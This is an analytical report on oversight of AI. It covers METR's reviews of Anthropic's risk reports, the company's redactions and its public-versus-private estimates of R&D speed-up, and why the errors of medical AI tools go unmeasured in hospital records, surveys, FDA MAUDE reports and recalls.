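In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

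The November project gave METR much greater access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent more than 11 weeks on it, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They did about 15 interviews and examined internal data on model performance, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

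Anthropic was both developer and deployer in this case, because its staff were using its models to do AI research. Nobody had to combine one company's data on model outputs with another company's data on outcomes. The remaining obstacles came from Anthropic's incentives as a company.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index combining scores on many tests, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

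A reader who sees only the index might settle on almost any figure in that range. METR had more evidence, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

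Because METR was allowed to mention the redactions, readers know that other evidence exists and roughly what it concerns. Without that disclosure, they would have seen an estimate of about two beside some rather inconclusive test scores and might reasonably have thought METR overconfident. Readers still cannot tell whether they would have interpreted the redacted evidence the same way, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

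*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to speed up. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the missing details made them harder to check. His argument is serious if faster AI development is itself dangerous, but outsiders cannot judge whether a particular redaction was justified on those grounds without seeing the redacted information.

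METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

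The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Both mattered because the company's safety policy attached consequences to progress of about that speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

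An outside reader of the August report could not have reached that view from the published sentence. This kind of gap can also arise without redactions. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, had no redactions that the company asked METR to comment on, but according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it relied substantially on non-public evidence. That evidence included a survey of how staff used the models, and Anthropic had published only a summary of the results.

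## How do clinicians and hospitals shape what is known about medical AI?

A hospital is better placed than most deployers to find out how often an AI tool makes errors, because it usually has both the tool's output and a record of what happened to the patient. But an error appears in those records only if a clinician noticed it and wrote it down, or if the hospital looked for it.

### What clinicians leave out of the notes

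A nurse or doctor can report an AI tool's error only if they know the tool was involved. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study, cancer care staff wanted to know more about which AI tools were available and how they worked, partly so they could catch errors.

Some clinicians may be using AI without realising it. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports a survey of 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, in which 35 (61%) said they had never used AI in their clinical work. Yet about 70% of American hospitals use AI to predict which inpatients will get worse, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). A few of the 35 may well have been looking at risk scores every day without thinking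 of them as AI, but we can't tell how many because the survey doesn't show what software their hospitals were running.

A clinician who does notice a mistake may simply correct it. If an AI assistant suggests the wrong dose and the doctor prescribes the right one, the patient's notes will show only the right one. In the Kenyan clinics described at the start of this report, reviewers found actively harmful AI advice in 115 consultations. In 48 of these (42%), the final notes did not include that advice, presumably because the clinician rejected it. The reviewers could find those 48 errors only because they had the assistant's output as well as the notes. A hospital would have to store its own AI's drafts to make the same count.

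Overrides are easier to count because software can log each one, but the log may not be very informative. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The study does not describe the alert as AI, but doctors dismiss AI alerts in much the same way. Doctors overrode the alert 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared (60%). They had to pick a reason from a list, and the most common were that they would repeat the measurement (283), review the chart (188) or discuss it with the patient (179). None of these reasons indicates whether the alert was right. In typed comments, some doctors disagreed with the recommendation, but there were only 98 comments.

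Sepsis alerts give staff even less reason to explain their overrides. Tuttle and colleagues calculated that the Epic model would have produced six false alerts for every true one at the three Boston hospitals if each patient counted once, and 24 if each prediction counted separately. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* rarely found that sepsis alerts were accurate or provided new information. Someone who has dismissed 24 false alarms is unlikely to write a careful note about the next alert, and if that alert was correct, its override will look the same in the log as the others.

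Doctors may also avoid recording a disagreement with an AI recommendation because they fear being sued. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, they may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information if they reject a correct one. The review also cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for the NHS in England had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor.

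The review recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a tool's advice, which would let anyone monitoring the tool see where they disagreed with it, though I can understand why a doctor might hesitate to keep that record.

A note explaining why a doctor ignored a sepsis alert could help either side in court if the patient later dies of sepsis, depending on how good the reasons were. One doctor interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* asked how they would defend such a decision if something went wrong.

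According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the scan, so a disagreement remains visible whatever the radiologist writes. The article also cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected radiologists to bear the legal responsibility for an AI system's harmful errors, and another 41% expected them to share it with the manufacturer. The survey measured worry about liability and did not count the disagreements that doctors have kept out of their notes.

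### Counting only the misses that someone finds

Verification bias arises when people check the true answer mainly for the cases a system flagged, and it can make a mediocre tool look excellent.

Suppose a hospital uses a tool on 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have the condition it is meant to detect. The tool flags 300 of the 500, so its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, is 60% (300 ÷ 500). Doctors examine everyone the tool flags and confirm all 300 cases, but they have no particular reason to examine the others. Of the 200 ill patients the tool missed, 20 later receive the right diagnosis and someone recognizes that the tool had missed them. The hospital's records now contain 320 cases, 300 of which the tool caught, so its apparent sensitivity is 94% (300 ÷ 320).

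The apparent figure depends heavily on how hard the hospital looks for misses.

| Share of the 200 misses found and linked to the tool | Misses on record | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 20 | 94% |
| 25% | 50 | 86% |
| 50% | 100 | 75% |
| 100% | 200 | 60% |

A hospital that finds half of the cases its AI tool missed will seem to have a much worse tool than a hospital that finds a tenth of them, even if the tools are identical. If a tool caught only 150 of 500 cases and the hospital found a tenth of the 350 it missed, the tool would appear to have caught 81% of cases (150 ÷ 185).

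Finding the ill patients the tool missed takes a lot of work. Suppose the tool also flags 700 healthy patients. Doctors would then find one ill patient for about every three flagged patients they examine, but they would have to examine 45 of the 9,000 unflagged patients to find one. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists the scarcity of confirmed outcomes as a reason monitoring medical AI is difficult.

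Hospitals can reduce the problem by finding cases in several ways, so that a patient missed by one could still be found by another. In *Hospital-Wide Sepsis Detection*, experts reviewed patients identified by any of six routes, including automatic alerts, a doctor's suspicion, positive cultures and screening of everyone admitted to intensive care. But they did not review patients missed by all six, who are likely to include the hardest cases to recognise.

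Leaving some patients out of a study can also raise a tool's apparent sensitivity. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. At the University of Michigan, which lost the most, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases would catch about 42% of all cases. Leaving these patients out is defensible, since no tool could have given much warning, but the lower figure is the better measure of how much sepsis the tool catches.

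The choice of method can decide whether a tool looks good, even with the same patients and scores. Tuttle and colleagues measured the Epic model's accuracy in two ways, on a scale where random scoring gives 0.5. The usual method, which takes one score per hospital stay, gave 0.86. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score from the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else, the highest score from the whole stay. When they instead checked hour by hour whether a high score meant that sepsis would follow within eight hours, the result was 0.62.

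The usual method overstates accuracy partly because it ignores false alarms earlier in the stay of a patient who later develops sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, so they have less time to set off a false alarm. Many hospitals mute alerts for a time after each one to spare their staff, so an early false alarm can silence a later correct alert. When the researchers simulated muting alerts for eight hours, accuracy fell to 0.53.

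### When an alert changes the outcome

A tool that works may look ineffective in hospital records. Suppose that 100 patients on a ward will deteriorate unless someone treats them early. The tool flags 60 of them and 140 patients who would have been fine. If clinicians don't see the alerts, the records will show that the tool caught 60% of deteriorations and that 30% of its alerts were right.

Now suppose staff see the alerts, treat the flagged patients and prevent half of the 60 deteriorations.

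| | Silent | Staff act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 | 30 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 40 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| Alerts followed by deterioration | 30% | 15% |

The tool has saved 30 patients from deteriorating, and both measures of its accuracy have worsened. A hospital that judged it by those two measures might switch it off.

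*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to offer radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It uses a model to pick the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

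In an invented example, a hospital treats 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 70 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. When everyone gets radiotherapy, the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died is 0.65, counting ties as half. When the hospital uses the model and stops giving the fast group radiotherapy, 20 more patients die and this figure rises to 0.75. The model becomes more accurate because the hospital's decision causes more deaths among the patients the model had predicted would do badly.

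van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen under simplified conditions, in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. The proof does not show how common it is. But it does mean that a hospital can't tell from accuracy alone whether a tool is helping, and the researchers point out that monitoring usually concentrates on accuracy.

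Sepsis tools are also harder to evaluate because an alert is meant to prompt the same cultures and antibiotics that Wong and colleagues required before counting a patient as septic. If a patient's organs were failing for some other reason, a false alarm could lead to cultures and antibiotics and then be counted as a correct prediction. The alerts were live at all four health systems in the study. Sepsis rates stayed in line with past rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was not large, but alerts from the old version were already live and could have raised the past rates too.

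Wong and colleagues also compared the alerts with the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. In the cases the model caught, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours earlier, depending on the health system. Some clinicians may have placed the order because of the alert, so the gap may partly measure how long they took to respond.

Running a tool silently, as the Boston hospitals did, avoids these problems but cannot show whether the alerts help anyone. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes another option, giving some patients standard care whatever the model predicts, but notes that this is difficult to arrange.

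### Which hospitals check their tools?

The best-known figures on how many hospitals evaluate their AI come from Paige Nong and colleagues, who published an analysis of a 2023 national survey in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. About 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. MedTech Dive reported that 61% of those hospitals had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, and Healthcare Dive reported that 44% had tested them for bias, which means making more errors for some groups of patients than for others.

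These percentages depend on how many of its models a hospital must test to be counted. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of the same survey for the US health department, found that 44% of hospitals had tested all or most of their models for bias in 2023, while 73% had tested at least a few. Nong's figures are close to the stricter count.

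By 2024, the share that had tested all or most of their models had risen to 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. That year's survey was also the first to cover evaluation or monitoring after a model goes into use, which 58% did for all or most models. Results varied widely by kind of hospital. The breakdown below also appears to use the strict count.

| Hospitals, 2024 | Use predictive AI | Test accuracy | Test for bias | Evaluate after introduction |
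|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |

The last three columns cover only hospitals that use predictive AI. Independent hospitals evaluate least on all three measures, and the gap is growing. Between 2023 and 2024, the share that tested for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among hospitals in systems and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals.

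Money and expertise probably explain much of this. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that Nong's team found hospitals were more likely to evaluate their models if they had high operating margins or had built the models themselves. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports the team's suggestion that other hospitals might be put off by the cost, lack the technical capacity, underestimate the possible harm or believe that evaluation isn't required.

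The survey may well make hospitals look more careful than they are. Only 51% responded in 2024, and *From exchange to action*, which used the same survey, notes that small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were less likely to answer. Chang and colleagues gave extra weight to under-represented kinds of hospital, which corrects for having too few small hospitals but not for the possibility that those that answered were better organised than those that didn't. Between 15% and 21% of hospitals, depending on the question, did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models, although the survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's technology.

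The question also allowed for evaluations using data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could say yes because a larger one in the same group had tested the model on its own patients. Such a test may reveal little about how well the model works at the small hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes results for the first Epic sepsis model at nine hospitals in one network. The model's accuracy ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

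More recent surveys are less informative about evaluation. Richwine and colleagues' paper on the 2025 national survey covers adoption but not evaluation. It found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI, mostly to write up notes from recorded consultations. Critical access hospitals were less likely than others to use predictive AI, after adjustment for other characteristics, but there was no clear difference for generative AI. Generative AI is therefore reaching some of the hospitals that have been least likely to evaluate predictive AI.

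Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports a more encouraging result from 2026, with 92% of health systems saying they evaluated outside AI tools before using them. But it covered only 25 executives, and what they called evaluation ranged from formal testing to limited pilots.

### Where researchers run the trials

Trials could make up for the hospitals that do not measure anything, if researchers ran them there. Reviews of randomised trials give a fair picture of where they take place. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* covers 54 trials across 17 countries, including 17 trials in the United States, 8 in China and 5 in South Korea. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* covers 31 trials, including 11 in the United States and one in Nigeria, and 27 of the 31 each took place in only one country.

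Many trials also depend on one institution. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* summarises an earlier review of 39 trials, in which 59% had a single centre and 77% favoured the AI tool. Of the heart trials, 58% ran at more than one centre. These counts do not show whether the centres were teaching hospitals or small local ones, which matters more than the number of centres for judging whether the results apply elsewhere.

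About 56 million Americans live in rural areas, by one official definition, but there is little research on medical AI there. In *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, Brown and Davis (2025) searched for studies published since 2010 and found 26. Fourteen of these were about predictive models, and only two of the 14 tested a model in a clinical trial. None of the 26 dealt with generative AI.

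Studies that check a tool's predictions without running a trial have a similar slant. Patel and colleagues found 22 outside evaluations of Epic's prediction tools, most of them at university health systems such as Michigan, Yale and Duke. The first sepsis model had an average accuracy of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported from three sites. A tool that predicts death within about a year scored 0.76, compared with Epic's 0.89, while one that predicts deterioration came close to Epic's figure. The researchers warn that unfavourable results may be less likely to be published, so even these averages could be too high.

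### Do the tools work best in the hospitals that measure them?

Published evaluations of medical AI come from hospitals that chose to measure. If those hospitals also get better results from their models than other hospitals do, the published figures are too optimistic for the others, a problem called site selection bias. This seems to be untested, since the surveys record which hospitals evaluate their models but not what they found.

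Medical AI models are likely to work better in hospitals that measure how well they perform. A hospital with data specialists can tune a model to its own patients, choose a sensible threshold and notice when accuracy falls. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits to tune the second version of its sepsis model. A very small hospital could take years to accumulate that many.

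But the hospitals that do most of the measuring also treat some of the most complicated patients, whose outcomes may be harder to predict. In the network of nine hospitals, the sepsis model did worst at the two with the highest sepsis rates, about 12%. At Duke, a tool that predicted which patients would return to hospital scored 0.76 at the Raleigh hospital and 0.72 at the main university hospital.

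Wong and colleagues' results also don't fit the idea that prestigious hospitals get the best performance. The second version of the sepsis model scored highest, at 0.92, at MetroHealth in Cleveland, a safety-net hospital (one that treats many poor or uninsured patients). It scored lowest, at 0.82, at the University of Michigan, whose researchers had exposed the weakness of the first version. The ranking changes with the measure, though. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 20% of flagged patients at MetroHealth had sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University, partly because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

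All four of those health systems had tuned the model and had researchers to study it, so they are not representative of an independent rural hospital that turned the model on and never checked how well it worked. Such a hospital might have patients with simpler conditions and a badly chosen threshold, and nobody knows which would matter more.

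## What do official reports on AI medical devices capture?

A hospital may have to file a report when an AI tool seriously harms someone, even if the hospital never measures the tool's accuracy. In the United States, these reports end up with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes them in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The FDA has authorised at least 1,357 devices that use AI, and *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that 78% of them are in radiology. The database covers only products that the FDA regulates as devices, so it generally contains no reports about chatbots that give patients bad advice.

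### Who has to report, and what

The reporting rule dates from 1995, when a typical device was hardware such as a hip implant. It assigns different duties to different people.

| Who | Deaths | Serious injuries | Malfunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Must tell the FDA | Must tell the FDA | Must tell the FDA if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone |
| Importers | Must tell the FDA and the manufacturer | Must tell the FDA and the manufacturer | Must tell the manufacturer |
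| Hospitals and other facilities that use devices | Must tell the FDA and the manufacturer | Must tell the manufacturer | No duty |
| Clinicians, patients and carers | May report | May report | May report |

A death or serious injury is reportable if the device may have caused or contributed to it, including through bad design, poor labelling or user error. A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A malfunction is a failure to perform as intended. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report, or five working days if they must act quickly to prevent substantial harm to the public.

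The FDA therefore depends on manufacturers for most of what it learns about malfunctions, and manufacturers can report only what they hear. A hospital that notices a malfunction in time to prevent an injury isn't required to tell anyone, and a doctor's private office isn't required to report even a death. Individual clinicians can volunteer a report, but they have the same reasons not to as they have for leaving errors out of patients' notes.

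### Errors that fit no category

Suppose an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans catches 92 of every 100 bleeds in its first year. The hospital then buys new scanners, and the tool catches only 84, so it misses 16 bleeds per 100 instead of 8. A doctor who finds a missed bleed cannot tell whether it is one of the extra ones. The manufacturer never promised that the tool would catch everything, so no single miss is clearly a malfunction. If a patient is seriously harmed, the hospital may well have to report an injury, but that report will describe one patient and will not mention that the tool has become worse.

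*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a tool that estimates a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient is healthy, the tool isn't necessarily wrong, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the tool gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 of them are ill, it is badly miscalibrated, but nobody can see this without looking at all 100 results.

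Poor results in one group of patients are just as hard to report. Suppose the scan tool is used on 1,000 patients with bleeding, 900 from a large group and 100 from a small one. It detects 93% of bleeds in the large group and 63% in the small one, so its overall rate is still a respectable 90%. A hospital that treats ten patients from the small group each year would see about four misses and have little reason to suspect a pattern.

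Some tools are merely useless. If emergency doctors find that a triage program doesn't help them, they will probably ignore it, and nobody will have a malfunction to report.

Babic and his co-authors suggest that manufacturers also send the FDA quarterly updates, whether or not anyone has been hurt, on changes in a device's training data or conditions of use, with checks for unstable results. They concede, though, that the patient population can change without the manufacturer knowing.

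### Inside 943 reports

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, or little more than one report per device over 14 years. Two kinds of product account for 63% of the reports. A laboratory machine that identifies microbes had 319, mostly about misidentified organisms, and a DarioHealth blood glucose meter that works with a phone app had 275.

The paper's own table doesn't support its more extreme figure, that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports. The four product types with the most reports account for 776 of the 943, or 82%, and four devices could hardly have more reports than those four types combined. The reports are very concentrated by either figure, but I would not rely on the paper's comparison with devices without AI, for which it gives about 85%.

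Manufacturers and others classified 857 of the events as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Both people who died had used the glucose meter, but neither report linked the death to the meter. One of the injuries involved HeartFlow, a service that analyses scans of the heart's arteries. A patient received a negative result, later developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company found that one of its analysts had made the mistake and that the software had worked. Babic and his co-authors consider "injury" the wrong label here, which seems a little harsh, since the FDA's rule covers human error too. But someone who judged the software by counting injuries would be misled.

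Many reports also lack basic facts, and the gaps are larger for AI devices than for devices in general.

| Missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

(The counts that the paper prints beside the 73% come to only 65%, which would still be well above the figure for all devices.)

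The missing locations are a serious loss for AI in particular. The first Epic sepsis model ranged from nearly useless to fairly good within one network of nine hospitals. If a device in MAUDE varied as much, nobody could use the reports to find the hospitals where it was failing, because none of the 943 reports includes a location. Some of the other gaps probably come from reports about the glucose meter, which patients use at home. DarioHealth recorded that one user refused to help it troubleshoot and another never answered its messages.

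The two most reported products are not necessarily the worst. Babic and his co-authors warn that their manufacturers may simply be more diligent about reporting, and MAUDE doesn't record how much each product is used, so its report counts can't be converted into failure rates. A small number of reports doesn't show that a product is safe, either. A system that lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely had only two, and both were reports of it failing to send emergency alerts to the right people.

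### Which reports are about the AI?

An AI device can fail for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a flat battery or an expired test strip. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* describes each report as having a short written account of the event and often a comment from the manufacturer, so researchers have tried to sort the reports by cause by reading them.

*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed each of 429 reports. The AI may have played a part in 108 of them (25%), and another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to tell. The share of reports in which AI played a part is therefore at most 25% if it had no role in the unclear cases, and could be as high as 60% if it had a role in all of them.

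Another analysis covered 266 safety events over six years. According to Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, 82% involved problems in getting the AI the data it needed, and 11% involved faults in the device, including its algorithms. About 16% of the events harmed a patient. Mistakes in using the devices were more common among the harmful events than among the rest, so looking only for faulty algorithms would miss much of the harm.

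Reuters looked at 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 on devices that the FDA lists as using AI, and found that at least 115 (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. That share is probably a poor guide to how often the AI was at fault, because a patient may report that a glucose reading was wrong without knowing or caring that software produced it.

The manufacturer often makes the final judgment about what caused a reported problem. At least 16 of the reports said that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to user confusion and the way the data were displayed, and declined to explain each case fully. Its conclusion may be right, but outsiders have only the company's summary of an investigation into its own product. The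 FDA could investigate such cases itself, though it has fewer people to do so. A unit that assessed the safety of AI devices lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in 2025, according to former and current staff. The health department says it is trying to recruit more.

### A surgical device before and after AI

The best-known attempt to draw a conclusion from MAUDE is the February 2026 Reuters article *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. It concerns the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, the company that sold TruDi, announced that it had added machine learning, which can identify parts of the anatomy and work out a path between two points.

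In the roughly three years TruDi was on the market before the change, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and in most of those cases the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Two patients had strokes after a major artery was damaged. Both have sued, and Acclarent denies their allegations.

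Reports rose from eight in three years (about 2.7 a year) to 100 in roughly four years (25 a year), which is about a ninefold increase in frequency. That is far too large to be chance. But the number of reports depends on how many operations use the system, how often something goes wrong in each operation, and what share of the problems someone reports, and changes in any or several of these could have caused the rise. The combinations below are invented.

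| Operations | Problems per operation | Share of problems reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | × 9 | No change | × 9 |
| × 9 | No change | No change | × 9 |
| × 3 | No change | × 3 | × 9 |
| × 6 | Halved | × 3 | × 9 |

The AI version is nine times as dangerous as the old one in the top row and half as dangerous in the bottom row. Reuters does not give the number of operations for either period, so the reports alone are not enough to rule out any row.

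Use of TruDi may well have grown, since it was a fairly new product in the earlier period and companies advertise new features to sell more. The share of problems that were reported may have grown too. Surgeons who had heard of the lawsuits might have been more inclined to report a problem, and Integra LifeSciences, which bought the system in 2024, may have handled complaints differently from the previous owner. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

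Even if operations did become riskier, the AI would not necessarily be the cause. A surgeon might not have been using the AI features at the time, or another change to the system might have been responsible. The two patients who had strokes had the same surgeon, according to their lawsuits, which makes it harder to tell whether the device or something else about those operations caused the strokes.

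Integra says that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. That is a fair description of MAUDE but a weaker defence of the product, because most of the evidence that could settle whether the system played a part is not public. A court order protects the surgeon's records and the material submitted in support of one of the lawsuits. Sales figures, software versions and any logs from the operations would also help, and a manufacturer or seller is most likely to have them.

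The reports are still useful. Several people described the same dangerous failure, in which an instrument was not where the screen showed it. That is a good reason to investigate, however many times the device turns out to have been used.

They also took a long time to attract attention. One of the strokes followed an operation in June 2022, but the AI Incident Database (2026) did not add the case until March 2026, some weeks after Reuters published its story.

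### How many events never become reports?

Nobody seems to have measured under-reporting for AI devices, but many studies have measured it for drugs. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, collected 37 studies that compared the number of side effects doctors reported with the number researchers found or estimated by other means. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, or about one report for every 17 reactions. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%, or about one report for every 6 to 50 reactions.

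Serious reactions were not reliably reported more often than others. In general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 80% for serious reactions, compared with 95% for all reactions, but in hospitals it was still about 95% for serious ones. The share reported can also differ severalfold between similar products, as it did for the seasonal and pandemic flu vaccines.

Gaps that large make the third row of the TruDi table quite plausible. Reporting could triple by rising from 6% of problems, the median of Hazell and Shakir's estimates, to 18%, which is still within the middle half of those estimates, at its upper edge.

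Multiplying the 943 AI reports by 17 to estimate 16,000 events would be a mistake, even if every report concerned AI, because drugs and devices may be under-reported at different rates. Device manufacturers have a legal duty to report, while doctors in many countries report side effects voluntarily, so under-reporting should be less severe for devices. But the drug studies could count only reactions that researchers had some way of finding. When an AI tool and a doctor both miss a tumour, there may be nothing to count until the patient returns a year later, and by then few people would think of blaming the software. I would guess that under-reporting is worse for this kind of error than for drugs, but no study has established it.

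### Faults that companies acknowledged

Recalls offer a partial check on the reports, because a company that recalls a device, whether to correct it or remove it from use, has admitted something is wrong with it. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in the safety notices that manufacturers issued in 18 European countries.

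| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (3%) |

Companies had recalled 43 of the devices by the end of August 2024. Of those, 29 had no report in MAUDE, and 22 had neither a MAUDE report nor a European notice. Some of the 29 may have injured no one, since a company may find a fault in its own tests before it causes harm. But about two-thirds of the devices with an acknowledged fault had no MAUDE report, so the lack of a report is weak evidence that a device is safe.

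Whether a device has any report at all is more informative. Devices with a report or notice were about ten times as likely to have been recalled as devices with neither (27% against 2.7%). Part of this difference may be circular, because the study counted any report made by August 2024, and some reports may have followed the recall. Widely used devices also have more chances to be both reported and recalled.

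The manufacturer usually decides whether to start a recall. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 devices and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. Most of the recalls were for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate for devices that reached the market by the same route. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls.

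Lee and his co-authors suggest that investors may press public companies to launch products too early. Another possibility is that public companies sell more units, hear from more customers and have larger departments for handling complaints. The analysis adjusted for year of clearance, medical speciality and whether the device had undergone clinical testing, but not for sales, so it cannot separate these explanations, the same difficulty as with the diligent manufacturers in MAUDE.

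Both studies also examined whether devices with less clinical evidence were more likely to be recalled. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren and colleagues found a weaker link for devices whose summaries did not say whether a clinical study existed, and the confidence interval included no effect. Neither study could count faults that manufacturers fixed through ordinary software updates without declaring a recall, which may be the most common kind of fix for AI products.

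### Would other countries' records fill the gaps?

A fault that goes unreported in the United States might be reported in another country where the same product is sold, but other countries' reports can be hard to obtain. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, compared the databases of 20 regulators as of May 2025. Singapore lets only manufacturers and health professionals see its reports, and India's and China's are not public. Each country in the European Union keeps its own records, and in February 2026 the part of the EU's shared database meant for such reports was not yet running.

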